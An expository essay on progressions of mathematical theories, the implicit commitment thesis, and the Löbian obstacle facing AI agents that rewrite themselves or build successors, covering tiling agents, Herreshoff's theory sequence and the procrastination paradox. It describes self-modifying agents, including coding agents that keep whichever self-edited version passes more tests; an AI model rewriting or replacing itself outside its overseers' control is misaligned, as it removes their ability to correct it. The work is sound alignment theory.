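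The construction also works when θ is false. In that case suc(lim(e)) is not a notation, and T(suc(lim(e))) is inconsistent and therefore proves θ. So a computer can produce a "certificate" of this kind for any Π1 sentence, true or false. To tell whether the certificate is good, a verifier has to know whether suc(lim(e)) is a notation, which it is exactly when θ is true.

Turing's theorem also shows that theories at the same ordinal can prove different theorems. If every notation for ω + 1 gave the same theorems, a single consistent theory would prove all true Π1 sentences, which is impossible for a theory whose axioms a computer can list.

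### Why Feferman needed uniform reflection

Turing hoped to reach all true Π2 sentences, such as "the server answers every request", by adding a form of local reflection instead of a consistency statement at each step. In *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962), Feferman showed that this method does not reach all of them.

Everything in a progression based on local reflection follows from T and the true Π1 sentences. Each instance of local reflection has the form "if T(b) proves φ, then φ". If T(b) does prove φ, the instance follows from φ, which is already a theorem of T(b). If T(b) does not prove φ, then "T(b) does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the instance. Applying this argument at each stage gives the result for the whole progression.

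Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences, so a reasoner who starts with PA cannot prove it by adding local reflection along any notation in O, however long. A single step of uniform reflection is enough to prove it.

Feferman showed that if we start with PA and add uniform reflection at each step, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some notation in O. His proof is very intricate. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs, and the main idea of one of them is easy to see in the case of a server.

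We can order the pairs (n, k) for which the server has not answered request n by step k. Pairs with a smaller n come first, and among pairs with the same n, those with a larger k come first. A computer can compare any two pairs. If the server answers every request, each n has only finitely many pairs, so the ordering is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. If the server never answers request 7, for example, the pairs (7, 0), (7, 1), (7, 2), … descend forever. The ordering is therefore well-founded exactly when the server answers every request, and PA can derive that it does from induction along the ordering.

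We still have to prove that induction. We iterate uniform reflection along the ordering, with one theory for each pair, and suppose that the theory at some pair b proves induction up to each pair before b. The theory at any later pair has uniform reflection for the theory at b, so it can conclude that induction holds up to every pair before b, and therefore up to b itself.

This argument assumes the result for earlier pairs, which would normally require us to know already that the ordering is well-founded. Löb's theorem removes this requirement. Let R be the statement that the theories prove these inductions. PA can show that if PA proves R, then R is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves R. One more reflection step then gives induction along the whole ordering, which proves that the server answers every request. For more complicated sentences, Pakhomov and colleagues replace the pairs with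 a tree of attempts to find a counterexample.

As with Turing's construction, the proof goes through whether or not the claim is true. For example, a server that responds to every request by searching for a contradiction in PA never answers, so its ordering descends forever. If we still write down the theories for this ordering, they prove that the server answers every request, which implies that PA is inconsistent. They also prove Con(PA), so the theories are inconsistent.

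| Added at each step, starting from PA | True sentences proved at some notation in O | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | all Π1 sentences | ω + 1 |
| Local reflection | all Π1 sentences, but not all Π2 sentences | ω + 1 for the Π1 sentences |
| Uniform reflection | all sentences of arithmetic | always less than ω^ω |

The encyclopedia and Pakhomov and colleagues give Feferman's original bound for uniform reflection as ω^(ω^(ω+1)), while Walsh gives the slightly smaller ω^(ω^ω + 1). The figure in the table comes from Pakhomov and colleagues, who show that a progression of length ω^(n+1) + 1 is long enough to prove every true Π2n+1 sentence. For n = 0 this is Turing's ω + 1.

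They regard the existence of a bound as a negative result. Every true sentence of arithmetic is provable before ω^ω, so the length of the shortest progression that proves a sentence does not measure the sentence's strength. The length does reflect strength along natural orderings, such as the usual one for ordinals below ε0.

### Recognizing a genuine notation

No algorithm can decide which numbers belong to O. If one could, we could use Turing's construction to decide every Π1 sentence. Given a program, we would calculate the number for "this program never halts" and check whether it belongs to O. But Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide which programs halt. Similarly, an algorithm that recognized well-founded orderings would let us decide every sentence of arithmetic.

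If T is sound and a is a genuine notation, T(a) is sound. A verifier that wants to accept a theorem of T(a) therefore has to ask whether a is genuine, instead of whether T(a) is sound. However, according to the encyclopedia, recognizing a notation at which ψ is provable is at least as hard as recognizing that ψ is true.

We might try to avoid the trick by fixing one path through O in advance, with a single notation for each ordinal that has one. Feferman showed that the theories along some of these paths together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But Walsh points out that defining such a path is harder than defining the set of arithmetical truths, and that Feferman himself emphasized how little we learn about knowledge from the result. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that other paths miss some truths, even though they include notations for all the same ordinals. Franzén (2003),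 in the *Progressions of theories* discussion, stresses the generality of their result, which does not depend on how the theories are formulated.

Another approach starts from a well-behaved ordering. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, credits it to Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev and says it has led to precise comparisons of strength. A verifier that uses the usual ordering for ε0 avoids Turing's trick, because nobody has hidden a sentence in that ordering. The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the ordering is well-founded, as it did for Gentzen's consistency proof.

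### Autonomous progressions

Georg Kreisel suggested that the reasoner should supply this reason. In an autonomous progression, a reasoner may move to the theory at a only after proving, in a theory it has already accepted, that a is a notation. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows why the reasoner then learns nothing new from Turing's notations, because it must already know θ to recognize suc(lim(e)) as a notation. *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) gives the same rule for a hierarchy of theories about truth. We convince ourselves that a theory in the hierarchy is sound by induction along the ordinals, so we must be able to prove that its position is an ordinal.

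Kreisel meant the rule to describe predicative reasoning, so the theories concern sets as well as numbers and can state that an ordering is well-founded. Each theory the reasoner reaches proves that longer orderings are well-founded, and these give access to further theories. With φ as Veblen's function, one route passes through the ordinals

1, φ₁(0) = ε0, φ_ε0(0), …

where each ordinal γ is followed by φ_γ(0). Γ0 is the first ordinal beyond all of these, and no finite series of permitted steps reaches it. *Relative Predicativity and Dependent Recursion* considers several more generous versions of the rule, including autonomous progressions of autonomous progressions, and reports that they have the same limit.

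Weaver (2005), in *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, rejects the conclusion that Γ0 is the limit of predicative reasoning. His main objection is that the argument from γ to φ_γ(0) is essentially the same each time. Anyone who understands it and accepts ordinary induction on the natural numbers should be able to conclude that every ordinal reached this way is well-founded, and therefore that Γ0 is too. Weaver thinks no coherent philosophical position accepts all the ordinals below Γ0 but not Γ0 itself.

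Formally, the progression stops because each step uses a new theory, and none of these theories contains the general argument. Weaver's objection is therefore more convincing when applied to a person than to a program that follows Kreisel's rule, because a person can notice the pattern and ask why it should not continue, while the program has no rule that lets it conclude that it should.

He also argues that Kreisel's rule assumes too much. A proof that a is a notation shows that induction along a works for every set of numbers, but to conclude that the theory at a is sound, the reasoner needs induction for the property "everything this theory proves is true", which the language of the theories cannot express. Classical mathematicians would treat this property as defining a set, but a predicative reasoner cannot assume that every property does. This is also a serious problem for a verifier,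 because a correct proof that an ordering is well-founded may not justify induction for the property that matters for trust.

Weaver uses repeated truth predicates to reach a much larger ordinal, the small Veblen ordinal, and suggests that predicative reasoning probably goes further. *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) places the limit below the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, and adds that predicative reasoning may have no exact limit.

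### Does accepting a theory commit one to its consistency?

Kreisel's rule specifies which steps are permitted, but it gives no reason for someone who accepts T to take any of them. T itself does not prove Con(T). The usual reason given is the implicit commitment thesis, that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to certain statements the theory cannot prove, such as its consistency.

The idea goes back to Feferman, who remarked in 1962 that reflection principles express "a certain trust" in the axioms they extend (quoted in Horsten 2021, *On Reflection*). He later described reflection as finding out what one ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds, once one has accepted a theory. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) notes that the idea would also help to choose between PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA), because anyone who accepts PA would already be committed to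 the first.

The obvious argument for the implicit commitment thesis is that the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth. For PA, this argument needs extra axioms about truth. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) objects that Con(PA) then follows explicitly from PA and the theory of truth, so the argument does not show what accepting PA alone involves.

Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead of truth. A person is mathematically certain of a claim if they have no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of S but doubts an instance of local reflection, "if S proves φ, then φ". They must then have grounds for thinking that S might prove φ even though φ is false. At least one of S's axioms would then be false, so they would also have grounds for doubting the axioms, which contradicts the assumption. Certainty about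 S therefore extends to local reflection for S, and the same argument applies to the stronger theory formed by adding local reflection to S.

Brauer's argument requires a high standard of certainty. If it worked for ordinary justified belief, nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, yet Gottlob Frege had reasons for his axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. The argument also covers only local reflection, which never leads from PA to Goodstein's theorem, and it leaves uniform reflection open.

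Brauer also requires that people recognize the description of the axioms as describing what they accept. This requirement excludes the program that lists the axioms of T and adds 0 = 1 if θ fails. A person who accepts T need not recognize that program as a description of T, so accepting T does not commit them to θ.

Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, ask what follows if commitments obey two simple principles. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* gives a refined version:

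- If an efficient procedure, which a weak theory can verify, turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, then the second theory carries all the commitments of the first.
- If a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then accepting S commits one to "for all n, φ(n)".

Together these two principles imply a commitment to uniform reflection. For any formula φ, add to S every sentence of the form "if p is a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)", where p and n are particular numbers. S already proves each of these sentences. If p is such a proof, S can prove φ(n), and if it is not, S can confirm this by calculation. So the enlarged theory has the same theorems, and by the first principle it adds no commitments. But the new sentences are axioms, so the second principle gives a commitment to uniform reflection for φ, which is the general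 claim "for all p and n, if p is a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)".

Łełyk and Nicolai's result is precise, but it probably won't persuade someone who doubts the conclusion. The second principle lets us go from a series of cases to a general claim, which we cannot always do in PA. It applies only to axioms, but this limits it less than it seems to, because the first principle lets us turn theorems into axioms. Neither principle alone has to add any new arithmetical theorems to PA, so a doubter can accept either one and reject the other.

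Walter Dean, who named the thesis in 2014, argues that some positions in the philosophy of mathematics justify a theory without justifying anything stronger. He calls such theories epistemically stable. If he is right, someone can reasonably accept one of them without accepting a stronger theory.

Dean's first example is Tait's account of finitism, on which PRA contains exactly the finitary theorems. Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of PRA after constructing the function it describes. But the finitist has no general concept of a function, and so cannot judge that all the axioms of PRA are correct.

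His other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA proves exactly the truths we can see from our understanding of the natural numbers alone. To see that PA is consistent, we also need to understand what a formal proof is. *A defense of Isaacson's thesis* (Dopico, 2024) raises and answers the objection that PA proves some truths that do not seem purely arithmetical in this sense.

Dean also points out that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of induction along ordinals. A person who accepts PA would therefore be implicitly committed to such induction, perhaps without having thought about infinite ordinals. Brauer does not find this implausible and regards the disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

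Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to the finitist, because the finitist never grasps PRA as a single theory. In response to Isaacson, he limits the thesis to reasoners who have a general concept of proof, as humans usually do. His reply about finitism is consistent with his version of the thesis, but in making it he concedes much of what Dean wanted, since the finitist can accept every axiom of PRA without accepting Con(PRA). A verifier that converts WKL0 proofs into PRA proofs one at a time is in a similar position.

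According to Brauer's summary, Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza offer a compromise in which accepting a theory commits one to a set of principles about truth, but these principles need not yield any new theorems about numbers.

Horsten agrees with Dean that someone who accepts only PA has done nothing wrong. He therefore rejects Feferman's claim that one ought to accept more, but argues that one can come to know Con(PA) without a justification for it. He describes a mathematician who uses PA without ever having asked whether it is consistent. The mathematician first notices that they are disposed to accept whatever PA proves. They then realize that if they found a contradiction in PA, they would have to give up their work with it. They can then either reconsider their acceptance of PA or come to believe that PA is consistent.

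Horsten borrows the idea of entitlement from Crispin Wright. We are entitled to rely on a presupposition of our inquiries if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on assumptions that are no more secure. Horsten claims this entitlement only for consistency, so his argument would let a verifier accept PA's proofs of Π1 claims but not its proofs that programs halt.

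None of these arguments can correct a mistake in the original theory, though they can reveal some mistakes. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so anyone who accepts both the theory and its consistency is committed to a contradiction. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) applies a similar test to axioms about truth, counting them as trustworthy only if they are consistent with their own reflection principles.

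But a false theory can pass this test. If ZFC is consistent, one example is PA + ¬Con(ZFC), which wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will succeed. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is then also consistent, and it proves that all the axioms of PA + ¬Con(ZFC) are true of the natural numbers. So we can add uniform reflection to PA + ¬Con(ZFC), and keep adding it along any ordering that ZFC proves well-founded, without producing a contradiction. A reasoner who started with this theory could take all these steps and would still believe that the search will succeed.

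## The Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors

An agent that must prove each replacement of itself trustworthy moves down to weaker theories, whereas the reasoners in the progressions of Turing and Feferman move up to stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to know how an AI system could repeatedly rewrite itself and be sure each time that the new version would pursue the same goal.

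A design tiles if each agent approves a successor of the same design, which approves another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains trust in this setting as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. The Löbian obstacle is an agent's inability to give such a proof.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

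In the simplest model, an agent A reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and describes A's surroundings well enough to predict the results of its actions. A has a goal G, such as "the server never outputs X", and a list of possible actions. It may take an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing.

One possible action is to build a second agent, B, and put it in charge of the server. B has the same goal, reasons in the same theory and follows the same rule. A does not know in advance what B will do, and if it could work that out for every situation, it would have less reason to build B. So A has to argue from B's design. Write "build" for "A builds B" and act(y) for "B takes action y". The argument has four lines:

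1. build → for some y: act(y). Once built, B will do something.
2. act(y) → Prov(T, act(y) → G). B acts only on proofs.
3. Prov(T, act(y) → G) → (act(y) → G). **What B proves about its actions is true.**
4. build → G. Combine lines 1 to 3.

A can prove line 2 by examining B's program. Line 1 is necessary because an agent that never acts might not achieve anything. Weaver, who sets out a similar argument, suggests two ways to secure line 1. A may know a slow method that is certain to work and ask B to look for a faster one, or the goal can be defined so that a thorough but unsuccessful search is an acceptable outcome.

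Line 3 assumes that the successor's reasoning is sound. It is uniform reflection for a single formula. Suppose T proves line 3 for all y. T also proves that if the general claim "for all y, act(y) → G" is provable, then so is each case. So T proves that if the general claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the general claim itself. A can therefore establish line 3 only if it can already prove that every action B might take achieves G, whatever B's reasons for taking it.

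This still allows A to build simple successors. If B can only restart the server at noon or at midnight, A can check that both are safe. But A cannot approve a successor on the grounds that it reasons well, even though better reasoning would be the main reason to build a successor cleverer than A.

A more modest goal, such as "the server never outputs X", would not help. The consistency of T would then be enough to justify line 3, provided that a computer can check which action B takes, but T cannot prove its own consistency either.

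The rule also treats A's present program differently from an exact copy of it. A can keep running without a proof, because that is the default. To shut down and start an identical copy, it must prove that the copy will achieve G, and it can't. The same is true if the copy differs only in having a faster sorting routine. A may be able to prove that the new version would always do what A would have done, but it has no proof that this achieves G.

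### Each successor is a level lower

A can prove line 3 if its own theory is stronger than B's. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore consider a hierarchy of theories. Let T(0) be PA plus a description of the agent's surroundings. We build the later theories by adding uniform reflection at each step, as in Feferman's progression, but we fix one natural system of names for the ordinals, which rules out Turing's trick. An agent that reasons in T(α) is at level α.

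An agent at level α can approve a successor at level β exactly when β is smaller than α. In that case, T(α) proves reflection for T(β), which gives line 3. Otherwise, T(β) contains all the axioms of T(α), so T(α) cannot prove reflection for T(β).

The levels in a line of successors therefore form a descending sequence of ordinals, which must be finite, so every line ends with an agent that cannot approve any successor in the hierarchy.

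For example, the theory of an agent at level ω proves reflection for T(0), T(1), T(2) and every other theory at a finite level. The agent can therefore build a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses 1,000, the successor can be followed by at most 1,000 more agents, at levels 999, 998 and so on down to 0.

The agent cannot avoid the choice by building a successor that may use any finite level, depending on the task. A proof in T(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in T(n) for some finite n. The successor can therefore prove everything that T(ω) proves, and the agent would need reflection for its own theory to approve it. T(ω) proves that T(n) is sound for each particular n, but it has no single proof that T(n) is sound for every n, just as PA proves that each particular Goodstein sequence terminates but not that all of them do.

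Starting higher postpones the end. An agent at ω·2 might begin the line

ω·2, ω + 3, ω + 2, ω + 1, ω, 1,000, 999, …, 0.

It chooses the 3 at the start, and its descendant at ω chooses the 1,000 much later, when it may know more about how many generations the work requires. Larger ordinals allow more such delayed choices, but the designers have to accept a stronger theory at the start, including whatever justifies their belief that the ordering has no infinite descent.

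At each step the successor loses some of its parent's ability to certify programs. An agent at level 1 has uniform reflection for PA, the theory at level 0, so it can prove that a server which runs Goodstein sequences answers every request. Its successor at level 0 cannot prove this, and if its goal requires such a proof, it will leave the server switched off. The successor may still be far more capable in other ways. With faster hardware and a cleverer search, it may find proofs that its parent would never have found. But the parent cannot hand over to a successor whose theory is at least as strong as its own.

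The decline can continue below level 0. PA proves uniform reflection for any finite set of its own axioms, so an agent at level 0 can still build a successor that uses less induction.

Kreisel's rule for autonomous progressions lets a reasoner move up to stronger theories, but an agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model can never do so, because it would have to prove that the new theory's conclusions are true. So even if the agent has an excellent reason to accept a new axiom, it cannot justify building a successor whose theory includes that axiom.

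The limit on the number of generations would rarely matter in practice, because an agent at level ω can choose a number larger than the number of times any machine could rewrite itself. The weak connection between the levels and the quality of the successors is more troubling. Installing a faster sorting routine uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does, though it gives no reason to trust the new version less.

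### Four kinds of trust

An agent in the simple model has none of the four properties that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff would like an account of self-modifying agents to provide.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust: agents can go on approving successors without their theories getting weaker | An agent replaces itself every night with a version that reasons in the same theory |
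| Reflectively coherent quantified belief: an agent that expects to be able to prove every case accepts the general claim | An agent knows that, for every day n, it can prove the server is safe on day n, and concludes that the server is always safe |
| Reflective trust: an agent relies on its own reasoning without having to repeat it | An agent has a short proof that a proof of φ exists, and accepts φ although the proof of φ itself is too long to write down |
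| Naturalistic trust: an agent relies on sound reasoners that it finds in its surroundings | An agent accepts a theorem from another computer that it knows to be a correct theorem prover |

No consistent theory that contains PA can have the second property in its literal form, as Weaver's argument about proofs of 0 = 1 showed.

Weaver illustrates the last property with a machine M that is allowed to perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save work, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory S and reports when it has proved A. When the assistant reports a proof, M knows that S proves A, because it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S. But M needs A itself in order to act, and it has no reflection principle for S that would let it infer A from the fact that S proves A. M therefore needs the whole proof from the assistant and has to check every line,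 although it already knows that the check will succeed.

Weaver points out that changing M's permissions would solve this particular problem. M's designers could allow it to act on "S proves A" whenever it may act on A. This would also take care of proofs that are too long to write down. But it does not cover every case in which M ought to be able to act. Following a suggestion by Cameron Freer, Weaver considers a machine that has proved

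A, or S proves A.

M is permitted to act if the first half is true, and also if the second half is true. But M might be unable to tell which half is true, and it has no permission to act on the combination.

M cannot safely ignore the words "S proves" wherever they occur. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from both clauses gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The designers therefore need a principled rule for extending M's permissions.

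M's assistant only reports theorems. Weaver thinks a second agent that acts for itself is much harder to justify, because M has to approve in advance every judgement the agent might make. One solution is for M to ask the second agent for proofs, examine its reports and perform all the actions itself. The equivalent for a machine that rewrites itself is to protect some of its code from being rewritten. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the original agent in charge of every action, however much better its assistant becomes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and later Weaver, also found unusual constructions in which the second agent can act without the theories getting weaker.

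### Acting on proofs without proving them sound

One might suspect that the obstacle comes from asking A to prove too much. Nobody who relies on a proof has first proved that their methods of proof are sound. A hasn't either, yet it takes an action when it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G, and it could treat B's proofs the same way. On this view, A doesn't need to prove in T that T is sound, because it already assumes that T's symbols relate to the world in the right way whenever it uses a theorem.

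The objection is right about proofs that already exist, because Löb's theorem never prevents A from checking a finished proof and acting on it, whoever found it. But when A decides whether to build B, it has to approve actions based on reasoning that B has not yet done, and the objection does not explain how A's assumption would lead it to approve them.

One could add the assumption to T as an axiom. If the axiom is that T is sound, A now reasons in a theory one level stronger than T, and can approve agents that reason in T but not agents that share its new axiom. If the axiom is instead that T together with this same axiom is sound, the resulting theory proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If the assumption stays outside the theory and A's rule for acting remains the same, A still finds no proof that building B achieves G, so it does not build B.

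To avoid the obstacle, we have to change what A must prove before it builds B. *Working through a small tiling result* shows how this could work in a toy problem. A computer program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. We want the program, all of its successors, and their successors to accept the chocolate.

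A program is good if every program in every finite chain of successors starting with it accepts the chocolate. The obvious design accepts the chocolate and accepts any successor that T proves good. Such a program cannot accept itself, because T would have to prove it good, which amounts to proving that every program T proves good really is good. T can prove that a program that refuses the chocolate is not good, so T would also prove that T does not prove that program good. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would have proved its own consistency.

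The proposed solution redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good in this new sense. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about provability, which the diagonal lemma allows. A program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor only after finding a proof in T that the successor is good in the new sense, meets the definition by construction. T can prove this, so the program accepts an exact copy of itself.

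The first program has to prove that all its descendants will accept the chocolate, while the second has to prove only that each descendant will have a proof about the next one. The post credits this change to a forum comment from thirteen years earlier and acknowledges that the method is brittle. For example, the second program rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof exists.

The new definition is also safe only if T is trustworthy. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves that it can prove every sentence, including "this program is good in the new sense" for any program. A program that accepts the chocolate and then hands over to one that refuses it therefore passes the test. This cannot happen if T is Σ1-sound. The claim that a program is good in the new sense is Π2, so it is true whenever T proves it, and every program in the chain then accepts the chocolate.

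A precise version of the objection therefore works, at least for this problem. An agent and its descendants can rely on T without proving it sound. But T does not prove that all of them will accept the chocolate. A designer who accepts that T is Σ1-sound can conclude from outside T that they all will, but is then relying on an assumption that the agent could not prove.

### Whether real systems meet the obstacle

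Programs already exist that rewrite themselves without first proving anything about the new version. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent edits its own code, runs a set of tests and keeps the version that passes more of them. Such systems typically improve for a while and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its designers measure improvement.

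Löb's theorem does not affect this procedure, because the agent never has to prove anything about the next version. The assurance is weaker, however. A higher score is evidence about how the new version handles the kinds of task in the tests, but it provides little evidence about what that version will do in unfamiliar situations or about the versions it will go on to approve.

Engineers routinely prove whether a program ever outputs X when they have designed the program to make such proofs possible, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. One method divides the server's possible states into a finite number of groups and lists every move between groups that might be possible. If no series of moves leads to a group in which the server outputs X, the server is safe. The list may include moves the server would never make, since these can only make the check stricter. A self-modifying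 agent could restrict itself to successors it can analyse this way.

This would probably be enough for many purposes. It works less well when the successor's main task is to design further successors by methods its parent does not yet know. The parent cannot analyse designs that do not exist yet, so it has to argue from the general principle that the successor will build only what it can prove safe, and this brings back line 3.

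People have no such proofs about their own later judgement, yet they make plans that depend on it, and the plans often succeed. The argument for requiring proof is that small risks add up over many modifications. If each modification had one chance in a million of corrupting the goal, a billion modifications would lead to about a thousand corruptions. Risks do not add up this way when each modification is proved safe in a single theory, because every step is safe if the theory is sound and describes the agent's surroundings correctly.

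However, that second condition is hard for a physical machine to meet. A theory can be sound about arithmetic and still fail to account for a faulty memory chip or an administrator with a password, and every generation that uses the theory would share the mistake. So even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would remove only one of the reasons to doubt a long line of successors, and perhaps not the largest one for real machines.

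Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent people from building AI. The coding agents support this view, since people built them without solving the problem. The obstacle matters to someone who wants to explain in advance why a goal will survive many rounds of redesign, in terms the agents themselves can follow.

Later work keeps that aim but relies less on proof. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the Alignment Forum, covers the broader questions of when one intelligence can trust another and which properties agents will preserve when they can modify themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that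 reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that any such agents tile, and Demski and colleagues sketch some basic tiling results. An expected-utility agent can approve a successor because it expects the successor to do well, without a proof that it will.

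## Theories that trust an equally strong successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents run out of successors because each successor's theory has a smaller ordinal as its label, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. To avoid this, we could number the theories 0, 1, 2 and so on, and have each one prove that the next is sound. An agent that reasons in theory 0 could then build a successor that reasons in theory 1, which could build one that reasons in theory 2, and the chain would never end.

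### The naive sequence

Call the theories D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on, and say that one theory trusts another if it proves uniform reflection for it. The obvious definition is

D(n) = PA + uniform reflection for D(n + 1).

This definition is circular, because every theory refers to the next one and no theory comes last. But the diagonal lemma lets axioms refer to the program that lists them, so we can write one program that lists the axioms of all the theories. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that any two sequences of theories satisfying such a definition have the same theorems.

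Unfortunately, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Let Z be the claim "for every n, D(n) proves 0 = 1".

1. Suppose PA proves Z. Each D(n) contains PA, so D(n) proves that D(n + 1) proves 0 = 1.
2. One of the axioms of D(n) is "if D(n + 1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So D(n) proves 0 = 1.
3. This holds for every n, so Z follows. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if PA proves Z, then Z".
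4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Z.

Stiennon gets the same result from the fact that the definition of the sequence has only one solution. If every theory in the sequence proves every sentence, then reflection for D(n + 1) amounts to asserting every sentence, so D(n) is inconsistent too. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore satisfies the definition, so it is the only solution. Gödel's second theorem follows in the same way, because the definition of a theory whose axioms include its own consistency also has only one solution, an inconsistent theory.

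The four-step proof works only because PA can prove, in one general statement, that every D(n) trusts D(n + 1). If PA could prove this for each n separately but not for all n at once, the proof would fail at step 3.

### Trust that depends on set theory

Herreshoff's repair adds a condition:

D(n) = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then uniform reflection for D(n + 1)".

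Suppose ZF is consistent. For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code a contradiction, so D(n) trusts D(n + 1) without reservation. But PA cannot prove this for every n at once, because that would prove Con(ZF).

To prove that the theories are consistent, first work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let k be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition fails at k, so D(k) proves only what PA proves. D(k − 1) is then PA with uniform reflection for PA, D(k − 2) adds one more step of reflection, and D(0) is k steps up Feferman's progression. ZF proves that all these theories are sound. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, D(0) is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if D(0) is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.

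If D(0) were inconsistent, ZF could check the contradiction and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make ZF inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, D(0) is too. D(1) is then also consistent, because D(0) could check any contradiction in D(1) and would have to accept it. The same argument applies to each later theory in the sequence.

An agent that reasons in D(n) can therefore approve a successor that reasons in D(n + 1), whatever the goal. But every theory in the sequence also proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof resembles the one for the naive sequence, with "ZF is inconsistent" in place of 0 = 1. Suppose PA proves that every D(n) proves ZF inconsistent. Then D(n) proves that D(n + 1) proves ZF inconsistent. If n codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. If n does not, D(n) allows the inference from "D(n + 1) proves ZF inconsistent"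 to "ZF is inconsistent". D(n) therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent in either case. By Löb's theorem, this conclusion holds without the initial supposition.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard this belief as a defect. Because of it, an agent that reasons in D(0) would approve a server that responds to every request by searching for a contradiction in ZF. The belief is harmless if the goal is "the server never outputs X", for which the consistency of D(0) is enough, but it can be disastrous if the goal is that something eventually happens.

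### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice at the next step.

Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed eventually, and the agent trusts its own later reasoning. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing still leads to the button being pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can do nothing now. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

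*Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a human version. A mathematician claims that infinitely many people have proved a theorem. His proof relies on his advisor having proved it, her proof relies on her advisor having proved it, and so on without end. Nobody has proved the theorem any other way. PA rules this out because each advisor would need a weaker theory than the student's, and a sequence of such weaker and weaker theories must end.

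*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post about a MIRI workshop, points out that Herreshoff's agents procrastinate. The agent at step n checks that n does not code a contradiction in ZF, trusts the agent at step n + 1, and does not press the button. The theories avoid contradiction because they also prove that ZF is inconsistent. They imply that some agent will reach a number that codes a contradiction, lose its reason to trust the next agent, and have to press the button itself. If ZF is consistent, no agent ever reaches such a number or presses the button.

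An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox if its default action is to press the button. In Fallenstein and Soares's setup, the agent takes its default action unless it can prove that some other action is at least as good. It cannot prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, so it cannot prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button, and it presses the button. On their account, the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

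Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that continues unchanged by default and rewrites itself only when it proves that the new version is better. Fallenstein and Soares find that this default causes two problems. The machine cannot approve a new version that relies on the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory sound. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the present program might "prove" that the best possible action is the best and take it, so no rewrite could do better.

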